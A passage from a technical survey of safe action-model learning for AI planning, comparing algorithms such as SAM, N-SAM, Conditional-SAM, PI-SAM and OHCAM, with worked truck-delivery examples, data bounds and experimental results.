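Both conclusions assume realisability and error-free data. They also assume that the planner searches exhaustively, because running out of time does not prove that no plan exists.

As data arrive, the sound model can only become more permissive and the complete model can only become stricter. Aineto and Scala prove that both reach the true model given enough examples, but in the truck domain some of the necessary examples cannot exist. After the three failures above, the pessimistic and optimistic preconditions of Unload differ only in "package not at x". Testing whether this condition is necessary would require trying to unload a package that is both on the truck and at x. The algorithm detects convergence by comparing the two lists of preconditions, so it never reports that it has finished, even though the difference affects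 no state that can occur.

### What the paired models achieved

Aineto and Scala tested both models on four competition domains: Blocks, Driverlog, Miconic and Satellite. In the original domains, new transitions stopped appearing after the second problem and all methods performed alike, which fits the twelve-domain experiment. They therefore added parameters to the actions, which multiplied the number of different successful transitions by 10 to 30. For each domain they collected 64 to 169 successes and 166 to 903 failures, used half for learning and tested the models on the other half.

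Each model was graded by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision, the share of permitted steps that are possible, is always perfect for a sound model. Recall, the share of possible steps that the model permits, is always perfect for a complete model. The complete model generally scored higher early in learning, and the sound model overtook it later. The sound model did best in Blocks, where failures far outnumbered successes and preconditions were strict. FAMA scored highest in Blocks, partly because it considers only preconditions without negation. In Miconic its score sometimes fell as it received more data, and in the other two domains it ran out of memory.

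The complete model's early lead in F1 score does not justify executing its plans. F1 gives equal weight to refusing a step that would work and permitting one that fails, whereas a sound model is meant to avoid the failures. The score also measures single steps, and a plan needs all of its steps. If a model permits 95% of possible steps and the refusals are independent, it permits every step of a given 20-step plan only 36% of the time.

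The studies are hard to compare because one counts transitions until exact recovery, another scores individual steps, and the theorem concerns whole problems. Stern, Lamanna and colleagues confirm in *Evaluating Planning Model Learning Algorithms* that the field has no standard metrics or benchmarks.

### When new problems differ from the training problems

The bound holds for any distribution of problems, provided that the new problems come from the same distribution as the training problems. Soundness requires only that the environment's rules stay the same, in which case every plan that the model permits will work, however unusual the problem. A different distribution can still change how often the model rejects plans.

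Suppose again that Load also locks the truck's doors, and that one job in a thousand starts with the doors unlocked. The extra fact, "doors locked", raises the truck bound from 412 to 544 trajectories. There is still a 58% chance that none of the 544 includes an unlocked truck, in which case the learner keeps "doors locked" as a precondition of Load. On the training distribution, the learned model then fails on one job in a thousand, far below the 5% allowance. But if the company opens a depot where drivers always leave the doors unlocked, a planner using the same model will find no plan for any job there that requires loading a package.

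If the mix of problems changes but no group becomes more than c times as common as it was in training, the refusal rate is at most c × ε. With ε at 5%, a fourfold increase allows up to 20% refusals, and a twentyfold increase raises the limit to 100%, which leaves no guarantee. In the depot example, c is 1,000.

Refusals come from new combinations of facts about an action's own parameters, and from actions that were rare or absent in training. New locations alone cause no refusals, because the lifted rules apply to them unchanged.

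At the depot, a single record of a successful Load with unlocked doors would solve the problem. The planner cannot produce that record itself because its model excludes Load when the doors are unlocked, so someone who already knows that the action is possible has to demonstrate it.

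## What does each addition to the model language cost?

Plain STRIPS cannot describe a numeric fuel level, an effect that occurs only under certain conditions, or a Load action that sometimes fails. Juba, Stern and their co-authors have extended SAM learning to environments with these features. Depending on the feature, the extended algorithm needs more trajectories, takes longer to run or gives a weaker guarantee.

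### The same object in two places

When one object fills two of an action's parameters, a record of the action can leave its effect ambiguous, as with Inspect and its two locations. Juba and colleagues give the example of an action A(x, y) with a single record, A(o, o), in which L(o) changes from false to true. The action may make L true of x, of y, or of both.

Extended SAM stores what it knows as a clause: "L(x) is an effect or L(y) is an effect". Later records may settle the matter. If they don't, the algorithm has to work around the uncertainty, because STRIPS cannot express it. It replaces A with proxy actions, which are versions of A that the planner can use only where the outcome is certain:

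- One version requires x and y to be the same object and makes L true of it.
- The other version allows different objects but adds L(x) and L(y) to the preconditions, so the unknown effect changes nothing.

After the planner finds a plan, the system replaces each proxy with the original action. Juba and colleagues prove that the resulting model is sound and permits everything that any other provably safe model would permit.

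Each unresolved clause doubles the number of proxies, because the algorithm can handle each clause in two ways. Ten unresolved clauses turn one action into 1,024. This exponential growth comes from translating the clauses into PDDL. Juba and colleagues suggest that a conformant planner, which looks for plans that succeed under every remaining possibility, could use the clauses directly, but conformant planning is itself harder than ordinary planning. The number of proxies that arise in practice is unknown, because the twelve domains in their experiments never use an object twice in one action.

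### Alternative preconditions

When Load needs either a forklift at the location or a lift on the truck, basic SAM learning can wrongly delete both conditions. Juba and colleagues describe a simple remedy. The learner starts with every possible clause of up to k literals, each requiring at least one of its literals to be true. It deletes a clause only if the action succeeds when all of the clause's literals are false. The learner still deletes the single conditions "forklift at x" and "lift on truck", but it keeps "forklift at x or lift on truck" because that clause was true in every record. The safety proof still holds because the learner never deletes a true precondition.

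With the two new facts, Load can refer to five facts, or ten literals. These form 40 useful pairs, so with k = 2 the learner starts with 50 conditions to work through instead of ten. The running time and the data bound both have k as an exponent, so they are polynomial only if k is fixed.

### Numbers

*Learning Safe Numeric Action Models* (Mordoch, Juba and Stern, 2023) introduced N-SAM, which adds numerical variables to the model language. Preconditions can include linear inequalities, and an effect can set a variable to a linear combination of variables. N-SAM learns the Boolean part of the model as SAM does.

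Suppose the action Drive depends on two numbers, the fuel f in litres and the cargo weight w in tonnes. Each trip uses 10 litres plus 2 litres per tonne. The true precondition is f ≥ 10 + 2w, and the true effect is f := f − 10 − 2w. The learner knows neither rule and sees three trips:

| Fuel before | Cargo | Fuel after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 40 | 0 | 30 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 |

On a graph of fuel against cargo, the three starting states are the corners of a triangle. The states that satisfy a list of linear inequalities always form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Drive worked at all three corners, so it must work everywhere in the triangle. N-SAM uses the triangle as its precondition:

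w ≥ 0, f ≤ 40, f ≥ 20 + 2w

With more records, it uses the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains every recorded state.

To find the effect, the learner solves f′ = c + a·f + b·w for a, b and c, where f′ is the fuel after the trip. The first two trips give a = 1 and c = −10, and the third gives b = −2, so the learner recovers the true rule.

The learned model permits a trip with 35 litres and 5 tonnes and correctly predicts that 15 litres will be left. It forbids a trip with 15 litres and no load, which would have worked. It also forbids a trip with 50 litres and no load. The language allows a precondition that sets a maximum on fuel, and the records do not rule one out, although a person would assume that extra fuel is harmless.

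#### Learning from fewer records

With v numerical variables, N-SAM needs at least v + 1 affinely independent records of an action. For two variables, this means three points that do not lie on one line. Until it has them, it forbids the action in every state.

Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues later removed this restriction in *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* with a variant called N-SAM*. Suppose the learner has seen only the first two trips, both without cargo. The two points span a line segment, so N-SAM* permits Drive when the cargo weighs exactly zero and the fuel is between 20 and 40 litres. The learner cannot tell from these trips how cargo affects consumption, and infinitely many formulas fit them. It can choose any of these, since they all make the same prediction when the weight is zero.

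N-SAM* finds the directions in which the recorded states differ, computes the convex hull of those states within the smaller space these directions span, and adds equations that keep the planner in that space. After a single record of an action, it permits the action only when the numeric values match the recorded ones exactly. Mordoch and colleagues prove that no safe learner can permit more from the same data.

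#### Why there is no general data bound

For STRIPS, a finite number of trajectories is enough to solve most new problems, but no finite number is enough for linear preconditions, even with only two variables. Mordoch and colleagues prove this by showing that a safe learner of preconditions would also solve a problem from learning theory: learning a rule from positive examples without ever accepting a wrong case. Earlier work had shown that this is impossible for linear inequalities in two variables.

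The fuel example shows why. Suppose a dispatcher always fills the tank according to the rule f = 20 + w²/5. Every recorded state then lies on a curve, and a new point on this curve is never inside the convex hull of the earlier points. The learned model therefore forbids any trip with an unrecorded cargo weight, however many records there are.

A smaller model class avoids this problem. If each inequality involves only one variable, the learner can take the smallest and largest recorded value of each variable, which gives a rectangle. The learner then needs at most (4/ε) × ln(4/δ) independent trips, by a standard argument, or 351 when ε and δ are both 5%. But the rectangle for the three trips in the table includes a trip with 20 litres and 10 tonnes, which needs 30 litres. The triangle is sound in this environment, unlike the rectangle, but has no such bound on the number of trips needed.

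Alternatives are also much harder to learn for numbers than for Boolean facts. Suppose a marsh road is passable when the ground is frozen or dry, so the temperature must be below one threshold or above another. The muddy range could fall in any gap between recorded temperatures, so a safe learner can permit only the exact temperatures in its records.

Effects are easier to learn, because v + 1 independent records determine a linear formula in v variables. N-SAM can also learn polynomial relations if a person specifies the maximum degree. It treats products of variables as additional variables, so for a quadratic formula in f and w it uses five variables (f, w, fw, f² and w²) and needs six independent records instead of three.

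#### Running time and rounding errors

Computing the convex hull is the expensive step. With m transitions and at least four numerical variables, the time grows in the worst case as

m^⌊v/2⌋ / ⌊v/2⌋!

where ⌊v/2⌋ is half the number of variables, rounded down. For 1,000 transitions, this is 500,000 with four variables and about 42 billion with eight. Mordoch and colleagues describe the running time as linear in the number of observations, but this term in their own theorem is not linear with four or more variables.

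Their software could not compute hulls in more than eight dimensions. In Zenotravel, a domain about air travel, one action had 54 possible variables and products, so the experimenters told the learner which ones each action used (at most five).

The safety proof also assumes exact arithmetic. With rounding errors, a state just inside the learned region might be just outside the true one. According to Mordoch and colleagues, plans remain safe if each prediction is wrong by at most e, plans have at most ℓ steps, and every recorded state lies at least ℓ × e inside the true region. Even then, the guarantee does not cover goals that involve numbers. The last requirement is hard to check because the user does not know the true region. It also assumes that errors add up from step to step, which is reasonable for fuel consumption but not for an effect that doubles a variable, because the error doubles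 too.

#### What N-SAM achieved in tests

Mordoch and colleagues tested N-SAM and N-SAM* on ten domains with up to 80 training trajectories and compared them with PlanMiner, which learns numerical models without a safety guarantee. Neither N-SAM nor N-SAM* led to a plan that failed, although the plan checker allowed numerical differences of up to 0.1. PlanMiner's models led to unexecutable plans on all test problems in Sailing, 75% in Farmland, 36% in Rovers and 31% in Counters. In Farmland, PlanMiner missed the rule that a farm must have at least one worker before a worker can leave it.

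The safe models were much stricter. After 70 trajectories in Depots, they permitted 36% of the possible steps in the test data, whereas PlanMiner's permitted all of them. PlanMiner mostly solved more problems than the safe models in Depots, Driverlog and Rovers, but far fewer in Counters, Farmland, Sailing and Zenotravel. In Zenotravel, PlanMiner had learned that refuelling adds a full tank of fuel to whatever is left, rather than filling the tank to its capacity.

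A strict model can still be useful because a planner needs only one permitted route to the goal. Models that N-SAM* learned from a few Zenotravel trajectories solved 75% of the test problems, while those from N-SAM solved none. In most other domains, the two versions performed about equally well.

### Effects that depend on a condition

A conditional effect occurs only if some condition holds when the action begins. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a flu medicine that cures every patient but also causes an allergic reaction in those with a rare blood type. Its algorithm, Conditional-SAM, learns these effects and also effects that apply to a whole group, such as a lift stopping at a floor and letting out every passenger who wants to go there.

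For each action and each possible effect, Conditional-SAM keeps a list of conditions that might trigger the effect. A person has to specify n, the largest number of literals in a condition. Suppose n is 1 and there are two records of Unload:

- A heavy, fragile package breaks.
- A light, sturdy package does not break.

In the first record, the condition for breaking must have been true, so the learner deletes every candidate that was false, such as "package light". In the second, the condition must have been false, so the learner deletes every candidate that was true, such as "truck at x". Only "package heavy" and "package fragile" remain.

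The learner does not know which of the two conditions matters, so it permits Unload only when the result is certain, which is when the package is already broken, both conditions hold, or neither holds. A light, fragile package meets only one condition, so the model forbids unloading it until a record shows what happens to such a package. If no record had shown a package breaking, the model would permit Unload only when the package was already broken or none of the remaining conditions held.

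The proof assumes that each effect of an action has only one condition. If packages break when they are fragile or when their boxes are wet, one record of each kind is enough for the algorithm to delete both conditions. It may then leave out the effect and predict that such packages stay intact. Mordoch and colleagues explain how to allow several conditions, but they did not implement this because the learner would have to consider far more candidates.

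#### Why the data requirement can be exponential

Suppose packages can have up to 30 properties, and some combination of them might make a package break during unloading. If a new package has a combination that nobody has tested, the data fit a model in which exactly this combination causes breakage. A safe learner must therefore forbid Unload for this package, even if no package has ever broken.

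The lower-bound proof in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* uses a domain of this kind. Each problem has exactly n special properties, so one record tests only one combination. The learner needs records of about three quarters of the combinations to solve most new problems. With 30 properties, there are 4,060 combinations of three but about 155 million of fifteen. More computing power would not help, because the information is missing from the data.

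Limiting n makes the number of combinations polynomial in the number of facts. With |F| facts and |A| actions, Conditional-SAM needs at most

m ≥ (1/ε) × (|F||A| ln 3 + 2|F||A| ln 2 × (2e|F|/n)ⁿ + ln(1/δ))

trajectories, where e is about 2.718. For ten facts and three actions, with ε and δ at 5%, the bound rises quickly:

| Largest condition | Trajectories |
|---|---|
| No conditional effects | about 1,400 |
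| 1 literal | about 46,000 |
| 2 literals | about 615,000 |
| 3 literals | about 5 million |

The first row uses the ordinary SAM bound. The running time also has n in the exponent. Mordoch and colleagues prove that for any fixed n, no safe learner can improve on the growth of the data bound by more than a constant factor.

#### Accurate models that planners could not use

The experiments covered six domains with up to 100 problems each. The learner received about 80% of these problems. The learned models solved every test problem in Satellite, Maintenance and Miconic. They solved 25% in CityCar, 16% in Briefcase and none in Nurikabe, which has the largest conditions.

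The CityCar and Briefcase models permitted at least 99% of the possible steps, but their preconditions were so complicated that the planners ran out of time or memory. In CityCar, the planners solved fewer problems when the learner had more data. After one trajectory, the model lacked the action for destroying a road, and planning was relatively easy. Once the learner had added this action, the planners reached the 60-second limit more often. Conditional effects can thus make planning harder even when a few trajectories are enough to learn them.

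### Random outcomes

Suppose Load breaks the package once in a thousand attempts. The chance that 1,000 records contain no such accident is 37%. No finite amount of data can rule out an even rarer accident, so a learner cannot guarantee what will happen at every step.

Soundness must therefore refer to probabilities. With high probability over the training data, the model's predicted probabilities should be close to the true ones. A delivery can still fail, but deliveries should fail about as often as the model predicts.

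*Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds* (Juba and Stern, 2022) presents SAM+, an algorithm that learns a range for each probability. A range is useful because it reflects how much data supports the estimate. If 90 of 100 recorded Loads succeeded, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, would put the true success rate between 76% and 100% with 95% confidence. With 9,000 successes in 10,000 attempts, the range would shrink to between about 89% and 91%.

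SAM+ needs polynomial time and data. With high probability, its ranges contain the true probabilities, and planning with the model reaches goals almost as often as the policies that supplied the training data, or more often. The guarantee is relative to those policies, so if they delivered only 70% of the packages, the theorem guarantees only a success rate of almost 70%, even if a better policy could deliver 95%.

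The abstract of Juba and Stern's conference talk mentions an important restriction, that the different parts of the state must change independently. Suppose Load moves the package from x to the truck 90% of the time and otherwise leaves it at x. A model with independent changes gets the probability of each location right, but also gives a 9% chance that the package is in both places and a 9% chance that it is in neither.

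*Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning* (Deng and Juba, 2023) replaced this restriction with a limit on the number of possible outcomes per action. Each outcome can change any number of facts together. Load fits easily because it has only two outcomes. When this limit is fixed, learning takes polynomial time and data. The model permits an action only in states where the algorithm can guarantee that the model describes the action's outcomes accurately. In a later paper with the same title, Deng and Juba (2026) state that many benchmark domains meet this limit.

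### Learning any finite environment

A learner can avoid restricting the form of the rules by storing a table with a separate probability for every combination of state, action and next state. Such a table can describe any finite MDP. The algorithms E3 (Kearns and Singh, 2002) and R-Max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) learn these tables with guarantees.

Neither algorithm relies on recorded demonstrations. At first, R-Max treats any action it has not tested enough in a given state as earning the highest possible reward, so the planner tends to choose such actions. After enough trials, R-Max uses the observed results instead. E3 tracks which states it has tested enough, then plans either to collect rewards among them or to reach a state it has not tested enough.

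With high probability, both algorithms behave almost optimally after a number of steps that is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions and the length of the planning horizon. This resembles SAM's guarantee, but the number of states can be enormous. Thirty Boolean facts give about a billion states. With three locations and one truck, the delivery domain has 12 states for one package, about 3 million for ten and over 3 trillion for twenty. The lifted SAM bound stays at 412 trajectories because one rule applies to every package. A table has no such rules, so experience with one package does not help with another.

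E3 and R-Max also have to make mistakes to learn. For example, R-Max may try to unload an empty truck because it has not yet tested this action. Their guarantees are therefore unsuitable when a failed action is unacceptable.

### Where efficient learning stops

Some rules are short to write down but appear impossible to learn efficiently. Suppose a finite-state machine controls a warehouse gate. The machine has a limited number of internal states, changes state with each button press, and opens the gate after certain sequences of presses. The learner sees only the sequences and whether the gate opened. In 1994, Kearns and Valiant proved that an efficient algorithm for predicting the behavior of such machines from random examples would also break widely used forms of encryption.

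A DNF formula is a list of alternatives, each of which can require several facts. For example, Load might work with a forklift and a level floor, or with a crane and electricity. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz showed in 2016 that no efficient algorithm can learn DNF formulas in general, if a certain problem about random logical formulas is as hard as researchers believe.

Both results apply even to learners that are allowed occasional errors, and whatever form the learned model takes. A large neural network can represent the gate's machine, but unless the encryption is breakable, no efficient training method is guaranteed to find a network that predicts the machine's behavior.

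Safe learning of DNF preconditions also faces an obstacle that more computing power would not remove. The rule "Load works in every state except this one" is a short DNF formula, because it requires at least one fact to differ from the forbidden state. Any state missing from the data could be the exception, so a safe learner has to forbid Load in every such state. With 30 facts, there are about a billion possible states.

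Some useful models with alternatives are still learnable despite these results. If a formula has at most k alternatives, the learner can rewrite it as clauses of at most k literals and use the method for alternative preconditions described above. For example, "forklift and level floor, or crane and electricity" becomes four clauses with two literals each, including "forklift or crane". The obstacles arise when the number of alternatives can grow with the number of facts.

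The hardness results also concern the worst case, and they assume the learner receives only examples. A method may therefore still work well on the rules and data that occur in practice. Angluin showed in 1987 that a learner can identify a finite-state machine in polynomial time if it can choose its own test sequences and receives a counterexample whenever its proposed machine is wrong. A learner with only recorded demonstrations cannot run such tests.

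The table compares the guarantees and the worst-case costs:

| Feature | Guarantee | Time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lifted STRIPS | Every permitted plan works | Polynomial if facts have few parameters | Grows in proportion to the size of the model |
| Repeated objects | Every permitted plan works | Polynomial to learn; translation can be exponential | No separate bound |
| Clauses of up to k alternatives | Every permitted plan works | Polynomial for fixed k | Polynomial for fixed k |
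| Linear numerical rules | Every permitted plan works, given exact arithmetic | Exponential in the number of numerical variables | No finite bound |
| Conditions of up to n literals | Every permitted plan works | Polynomial for fixed n | Polynomial for fixed n |
| Random outcomes | Predicted probabilities are probably close to the true ones | Polynomial if changes are independent or outcomes are few | Polynomial under the same limits |
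| Any finite MDP | Probably near-optimal behaviour after trial and error | Polynomial in the number of states, so exponential in the number of facts | Same as for time |
| Unrestricted DNF preconditions | Every permitted plan works only if the learner refuses unseen states | Probably not polynomial, even if errors are allowed | Exponential for a safe learner |

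## What if the states are hidden, noisy or seen only in images?

The guarantees so far assume that the learner observes every fact in every state correctly and that the chosen language can express the true rules. Real records have gaps and errors, cameras produce pixels instead of facts, and people may forget to record a fact that matters. Gaps in the data can prevent the planner from finding some plans, but even one incorrect observation can make the model unsound.

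### Hidden facts

*Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) presents two safe learners for records in which some facts are missing. Both require the recorded values to be correct and the user to know the full start state of any new problem. The simpler learner, PI-SAM (Partial Information SAM), applies the ordinary SAM rules to a fact only in transitions that show the fact both before and after the action.

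PI-SAM needs the second reading even to rule out a precondition. Suppose again that Load locks the truck's doors. In one record, the doors are unlocked before a successful Load and the reading afterwards is blank. This proves that Load does not require locked doors. But if the learner deleted that precondition, it would have no evidence for adding "doors locked" to the effects. The model would then permit Load with unlocked doors and wrongly predict that they stay unlocked. PI-SAM therefore ignores the record for this fact, so any true effect missing from the learned effects is still a learned precondition, and the earlier safety proof still holds.

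If a fact is blank in every record, PI-SAM never permits an action that might depend on it. Le and colleagues show that no safe learner can do better. To bound the data requirement, they assume that whenever an action succeeds while an unnecessary condition is false, the record shows that fact before and after with probability at least η. The number of trajectories is then

m ≥ (1/(εη)) × (2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

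This is the earlier bound divided by η. If each truck reading is present 70% of the time, independently of the others, η is 0.7² = 0.49 and the requirement rises from 412 to 840 trajectories. With 10% of readings present, the requirement is about 41,000. Gaps that depend on the state can be worse. If the door sensor loses power whenever the doors are unlocked, η is zero and the learner never permits Load with unlocked doors, although the plans it does permit still work.

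#### Combining incomplete records

The extended version, EPI-SAM, also uses records that PI-SAM ignores. Suppose three records of Unload contain one door reading each:

- The doors are unlocked beforehand.
- The doors are unlocked afterwards.
- The doors are locked afterwards.

Unload does not change whether the doors are locked. They were once unlocked after it, so it cannot lock them, and once locked after it, so it cannot unlock them. In the last record, the doors must therefore have been locked from the start. Unload has now succeeded with the doors locked and with them unlocked, so EPI-SAM deletes both conditions. PI-SAM keeps both because no record has two readings.

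Sometimes the data fit more than one model of the actions. If the doors are recorded as unlocked before a Load and locked after the Move that follows, but their state in between is missing, then either Load or Move must have locked them. EPI-SAM therefore outputs a conformant planning problem, in which one fixed sequence of actions must reach the goal whichever model is correct. A Load followed by a Move is certain to end with locked doors, but a Load alone is not. If the robot can check the doors during execution, a planner can instead produce a plan that branches on the result.

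Le and colleagues prove that EPI-SAM learns in polynomial time and can solve any problem that another safe method can. The heavy computation comes afterwards, when a conformant planner has to solve the problem.

They tested PI-SAM on ten competition domains, masking each fact with a probability of 10% or 30%. In the test, its models permitted 80 to 100% of the possible steps and no impossible ones. FAMA, the learner that searches for any consistent model, permitted a similar share, but in the worst case 23% of the steps it permitted were impossible. They did not test EPI-SAM itself, only a simplified version without the conformant planner. This version permitted at most three percentage points more than PI-SAM, so the extension's practical value remains unclear.

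### Learning from very little information

PI-SAM is told which facts exist and which objects each action involves. Recent algorithms learn lifted models without some of this information. Gösgens and colleagues explain how SIFT, the 2025 algorithm that can learn from action sequences alone, invents the facts.

SIFT assumes that an action never sets a fact to the value it already has, so every action that affects a fact must flip it. Suppose SIFT tests a fact about locations that Move changes for both its start and its destination. After a Move from A to B, the next Move involving B must leave B, so arriving can turn the fact on and leaving can turn it off. If all the sequences fit this pattern, SIFT keeps the fact, which amounts to "truck at". The assumption excludes some ordinary actions, such as a Load that locks the doors whether or not they were already locked.

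Gösgens and colleagues' new algorithms, SIFT+ and SYNTH+, also work when the action labels leave out arguments. They illustrate this with an agent that carries packages across a grid:

| Actions in the trace | What else the learner must observe |
|---|---|
| move(from, to), pick(object, cell), drop(object, cell) | Nothing |
| move(to), pick(object), drop() | Nothing |
| right(), up() and so on, pick(object), drop() | The agent's cell and which cells are neighbours |
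| right(), up() and so on, pick(), drop() | In addition, any package in the agent's own cell, with at most one package per cell |

The state determines the missing arguments, so they can be recovered. The agent is in exactly one cell, so "right" can only mean a move from that cell to its right-hand neighbour.

The guarantee for these methods is about recovering the true model. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* proves that some finite set of traces is enough for its algorithm, SYNTH, to learn a model that generates exactly the same traces as the true one, so plans in that model are sound. The theorem does not cover a learner that has seen fewer traces, whereas SAM's model is sound from the first record onwards.

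A small training environment can suggest false rules. If a company has only two depots, "the depot where the truck is not" identifies a single place, and a learner might use this description in its model of Move. With a third depot, the description fits two places. SYNTH had this kind of problem in a version of the sliding-tile puzzle, where traces from boards smaller than 5 × 5 led to invalid descriptions.

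In the reported experiments, SYNTH's models matched the true ones in every check, although the action labels contained only about half the usual arguments. But the experimenters chose traces and environments large enough for the algorithm to succeed, which a user without the true model cannot do.

### Noise

Missing readings are much less dangerous than false ones. One false reading before an action can make SAM learning permanently delete a true precondition, as in the earlier faulty-sensor example, and one after an action can add a false effect. For example, if a sensor wrongly reports that the truck is no longer at x after an Unload, the learner adds "truck not at x" to the effects of Unload, and from then on the model predicts that unloading removes the truck from its location.

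More data makes the problem worse. Load has two true preconditions, "truck at x" and "package at x". If each reading is wrong 1% of the time, the probability that the learner keeps both preconditions after 100 recorded Loads is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. After 412 Loads, it is about 1 in 4,000. The sensor could leave low-confidence readings blank, since PI-SAM handles blanks safely, but this does not help with wrong readings that have high confidence.

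*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) uses probabilities instead of strict elimination. Its algorithm, OHCAM, learns conditional effects and quantified effects, which can change objects that are not parameters of the action. For example, wiping a plate with a dirty sponge stains the plate, and wiping a plate with a can on it knocks the can off.

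OHCAM gives each hypothesis a score:

α^(number of conditions) × ε^(number of wrong predictions)

Both α and ε are between 0 and 1, and ε here is a penalty for errors rather than a tolerated loss. Suppose α is 0.5, ε is 0.1, and the data contain 30 successful Loads and five failed ones. The package was elsewhere in all five failures, and the sensor misread its location in one success. The hypothesis that Load requires "package at x" makes one wrong prediction and scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The hypothesis that Load has no preconditions makes five wrong predictions and scores 0.1⁵ = 0.00001. The true precondition therefore scores 5,000 times higher, despite the false reading.

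Without failures in the data, the hypothesis with no preconditions would make no errors and win with a score of 1. OHCAM therefore collects its own data and causes failures as it does so. It simulates several steps ahead and chooses actions on which the leading hypotheses disagree. Its search for hypotheses starts with simple ones and adds one condition at a time, until it can show that no list with more conditions would score higher. Jewett and colleagues prove that this search finds a hypothesis with the highest score for a fixed set of data, but the theorem does not ensure that plans made with that hypothesis will work.

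They compared OHCAM with several other learners, including Conditional-SAM, the safe learner of conditional effects. OHCAM chose 100 actions itself, while Conditional-SAM received 100 actions from expert demonstrations with some random actions mixed in. Neither had noisy data in this test. The table shows the share of new tasks that each one solved:

| Domain | OHCAM | Conditional-SAM |
|---|---|---|
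| Satellite | 96% | 100% |
| Maintenance | 100% | 98% |
| Briefcase | 100% | 60% |
| Miconic | 100% | 82% |
| CityCar | 70% | 10% |
| Nurikabe | 96% | 0% |

Jewett and colleagues attribute Conditional-SAM's low scores to its overly strict conditions, which need more data to relax. But the success rate does not distinguish between finding no plan and executing a plan that fails. Where failed executions are unacceptable, OHCAM's 70% success rate in CityCar could therefore be worse than Conditional-SAM's 10%.

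The experimenters then corrupted the observations at rates from zero to 40% and allowed 250 actions. OHCAM's success declined gradually, while the other learners' dropped sharply. At 10% noise, OHCAM learned no false effects. In a test on a robot arm with about 5% noise, OHCAM solved all ten magnetic-block tasks and all five sponge tasks. Conditional-SAM's model could not produce a plan for any of the magnetic-block tasks.

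### Learning symbols from images

A learner that receives only images has to invent its facts before it can learn rules about them. Ajith and Chamzas (2026), in *STRIPS-WM*, do this with records that contain an image before an action, a number identifying the action, and an image afterwards. Their method has three stages:

1. A neural network turns each image into a short code and learns to predict the next code from the current code and the action. Images with the same code count as one state, which gives a graph of states connected by actions.
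2. A constraint solver assigns true or false facts to each state, and preconditions and effects to each action, so that the actions reproduce the graph.
3. A second network learns to recognise these facts in new images. Given an image of the start and one of the goal, a search finds the shortest plan in the learned model.

The solver also treats an action as impossible in a state if the action never occurs there in the data, although it can make exceptions at a penalty. Without this rule, the solver reproduced every recorded transition with only two distinct states, and none of the resulting plans worked.

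Ajith and Chamzas tested the full method on stacking blocks, a simulated dinner table with five objects, and photographs of a real table. For each domain and plan length, they used 200 pairs of start and goal images. They checked the plans in a hand-built graph of the true transitions:

| Domain | True states | Recorded transitions reproduced | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 16 | All | 100% at every length tested |
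| Real table | 71 | All | 100% at every length tested |
| Simulated table | 101 | All | Fewer as plans grew longer |

On the real table, the first network split the 71 true states into 111, and the solver merged them back into 71. Searching the unmerged graph succeeded in only 93.5% of cases, so the symbolic stage improved planning.

The simulated table shows that plans may fail to execute even when the model agrees exactly with the data. A plan can use an action in a state where nobody recorded it, and the data then don't ensure that the action is possible or has the predicted result. The hand-built graph covers only some of the possible arrangements, so some plans counted as failures might work on a full simulated table. But Ajith and Chamzas state that their theorems cover only agreement with the learned graph.

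The model can also be too strict. In one case, its plan used 20 actions for a task that takes four, because the data lacked an arrangement on the short route.

STRIPS-WM doesn't start with a full list of preconditions, as SAM does, and its solver is biased toward short lists. The facts it invents are also hard to interpret. For example, picking up the banana from one position requires facts b4, b14, b22, b24 and b31 to be false. A user who doesn't know what b14 means can't use it to write a safety constraint.

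Some grasps also failed when a simulated robot arm carried out the plans. The system could take a new image and plan again if the failed grasp left the objects in one of the 101 known states. But if an object ended up between two positions, the second network could not read the scene reliably, and the system did not recover.

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) avoids unreadable facts by having people supply both the concepts and the rules. A typical rule is that an agent moving right enters the next cell unless that cell contains a wall. The neural network only learns to recognise agents, walls and other concepts in images. Each of its training labels describes a whole trajectory, for example whether the agent reached the goal.

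In two grid games, this system recognised concepts more accurately and planned more reliably than a purely neural model and another neurosymbolic one. Users can also change the rules, for example to make a door open and close periodically, without retraining the network. But Andreoni and colleagues assume that the supplied rules are complete and that the environment is deterministic and fully visible. Unlike SAM learning, their system does not learn the rules. The planner also uses only the first image, so if the network fails to detect a wall in it, later images cannot correct the plan.

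If a SAM learner received its facts from either of these networks, every recognition error would give it a false fact. The symbolic proof would still be valid, but its assumption of correct observations would not hold.

### A weight limit that nobody recorded

Soundness can also fail when every reading is correct, if the language cannot express a necessary fact. Suppose the truck can carry at most 1,000 kg and every package weighs 400 kg. The drivers know the limit and never carry more than two packages, but the records contain only locations. SAM therefore learns the same three preconditions for Load as before, none of which concerns weight.

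Now the truck and three packages are at A, and all the packages must go to C. The planner can choose between two routes in the model:

- One trip: load all three packages, move to C and unload them, which takes seven actions.
- Two trips: deliver two packages, return to A and deliver the third, which takes nine actions.

A planner that looks for the shortest plan chooses one trip, and the third Load fails.

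The safety proof does not cover this case, because SAM's initial list of preconditions contains only conditions the language can express. As with the drivers who always refuelled in time, more records of the same kind would not help. Even if the drivers had done this exact job in two trips, the planner would still choose the shorter plan.

#### How could anyone notice?

Some learners would detect the problem from a recorded failure. In Aineto and Scala's version-space method, a failed third Load would contradict every model in the class, because successful Loads had the same facts about the truck and the package. The algorithm would report that no model fits, but it would not identify weight as the missing fact. SAM learning would not detect the contradiction, because it ignores failures.

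STRIPS-WM uses a related check during training. If two images have the same code but the same action leads to different next codes, training pushes the two images' codes apart. This can uncover a missing fact only if it is visible in the images. For example, a camera can show how many packages are on a truck, but not how much they weigh.

Active exploration can miss the limit too. If none of OHCAM's hypotheses includes weight, they may all predict that the third Load will succeed. Without a disagreement between them, nothing prompts the algorithm to test that Load.

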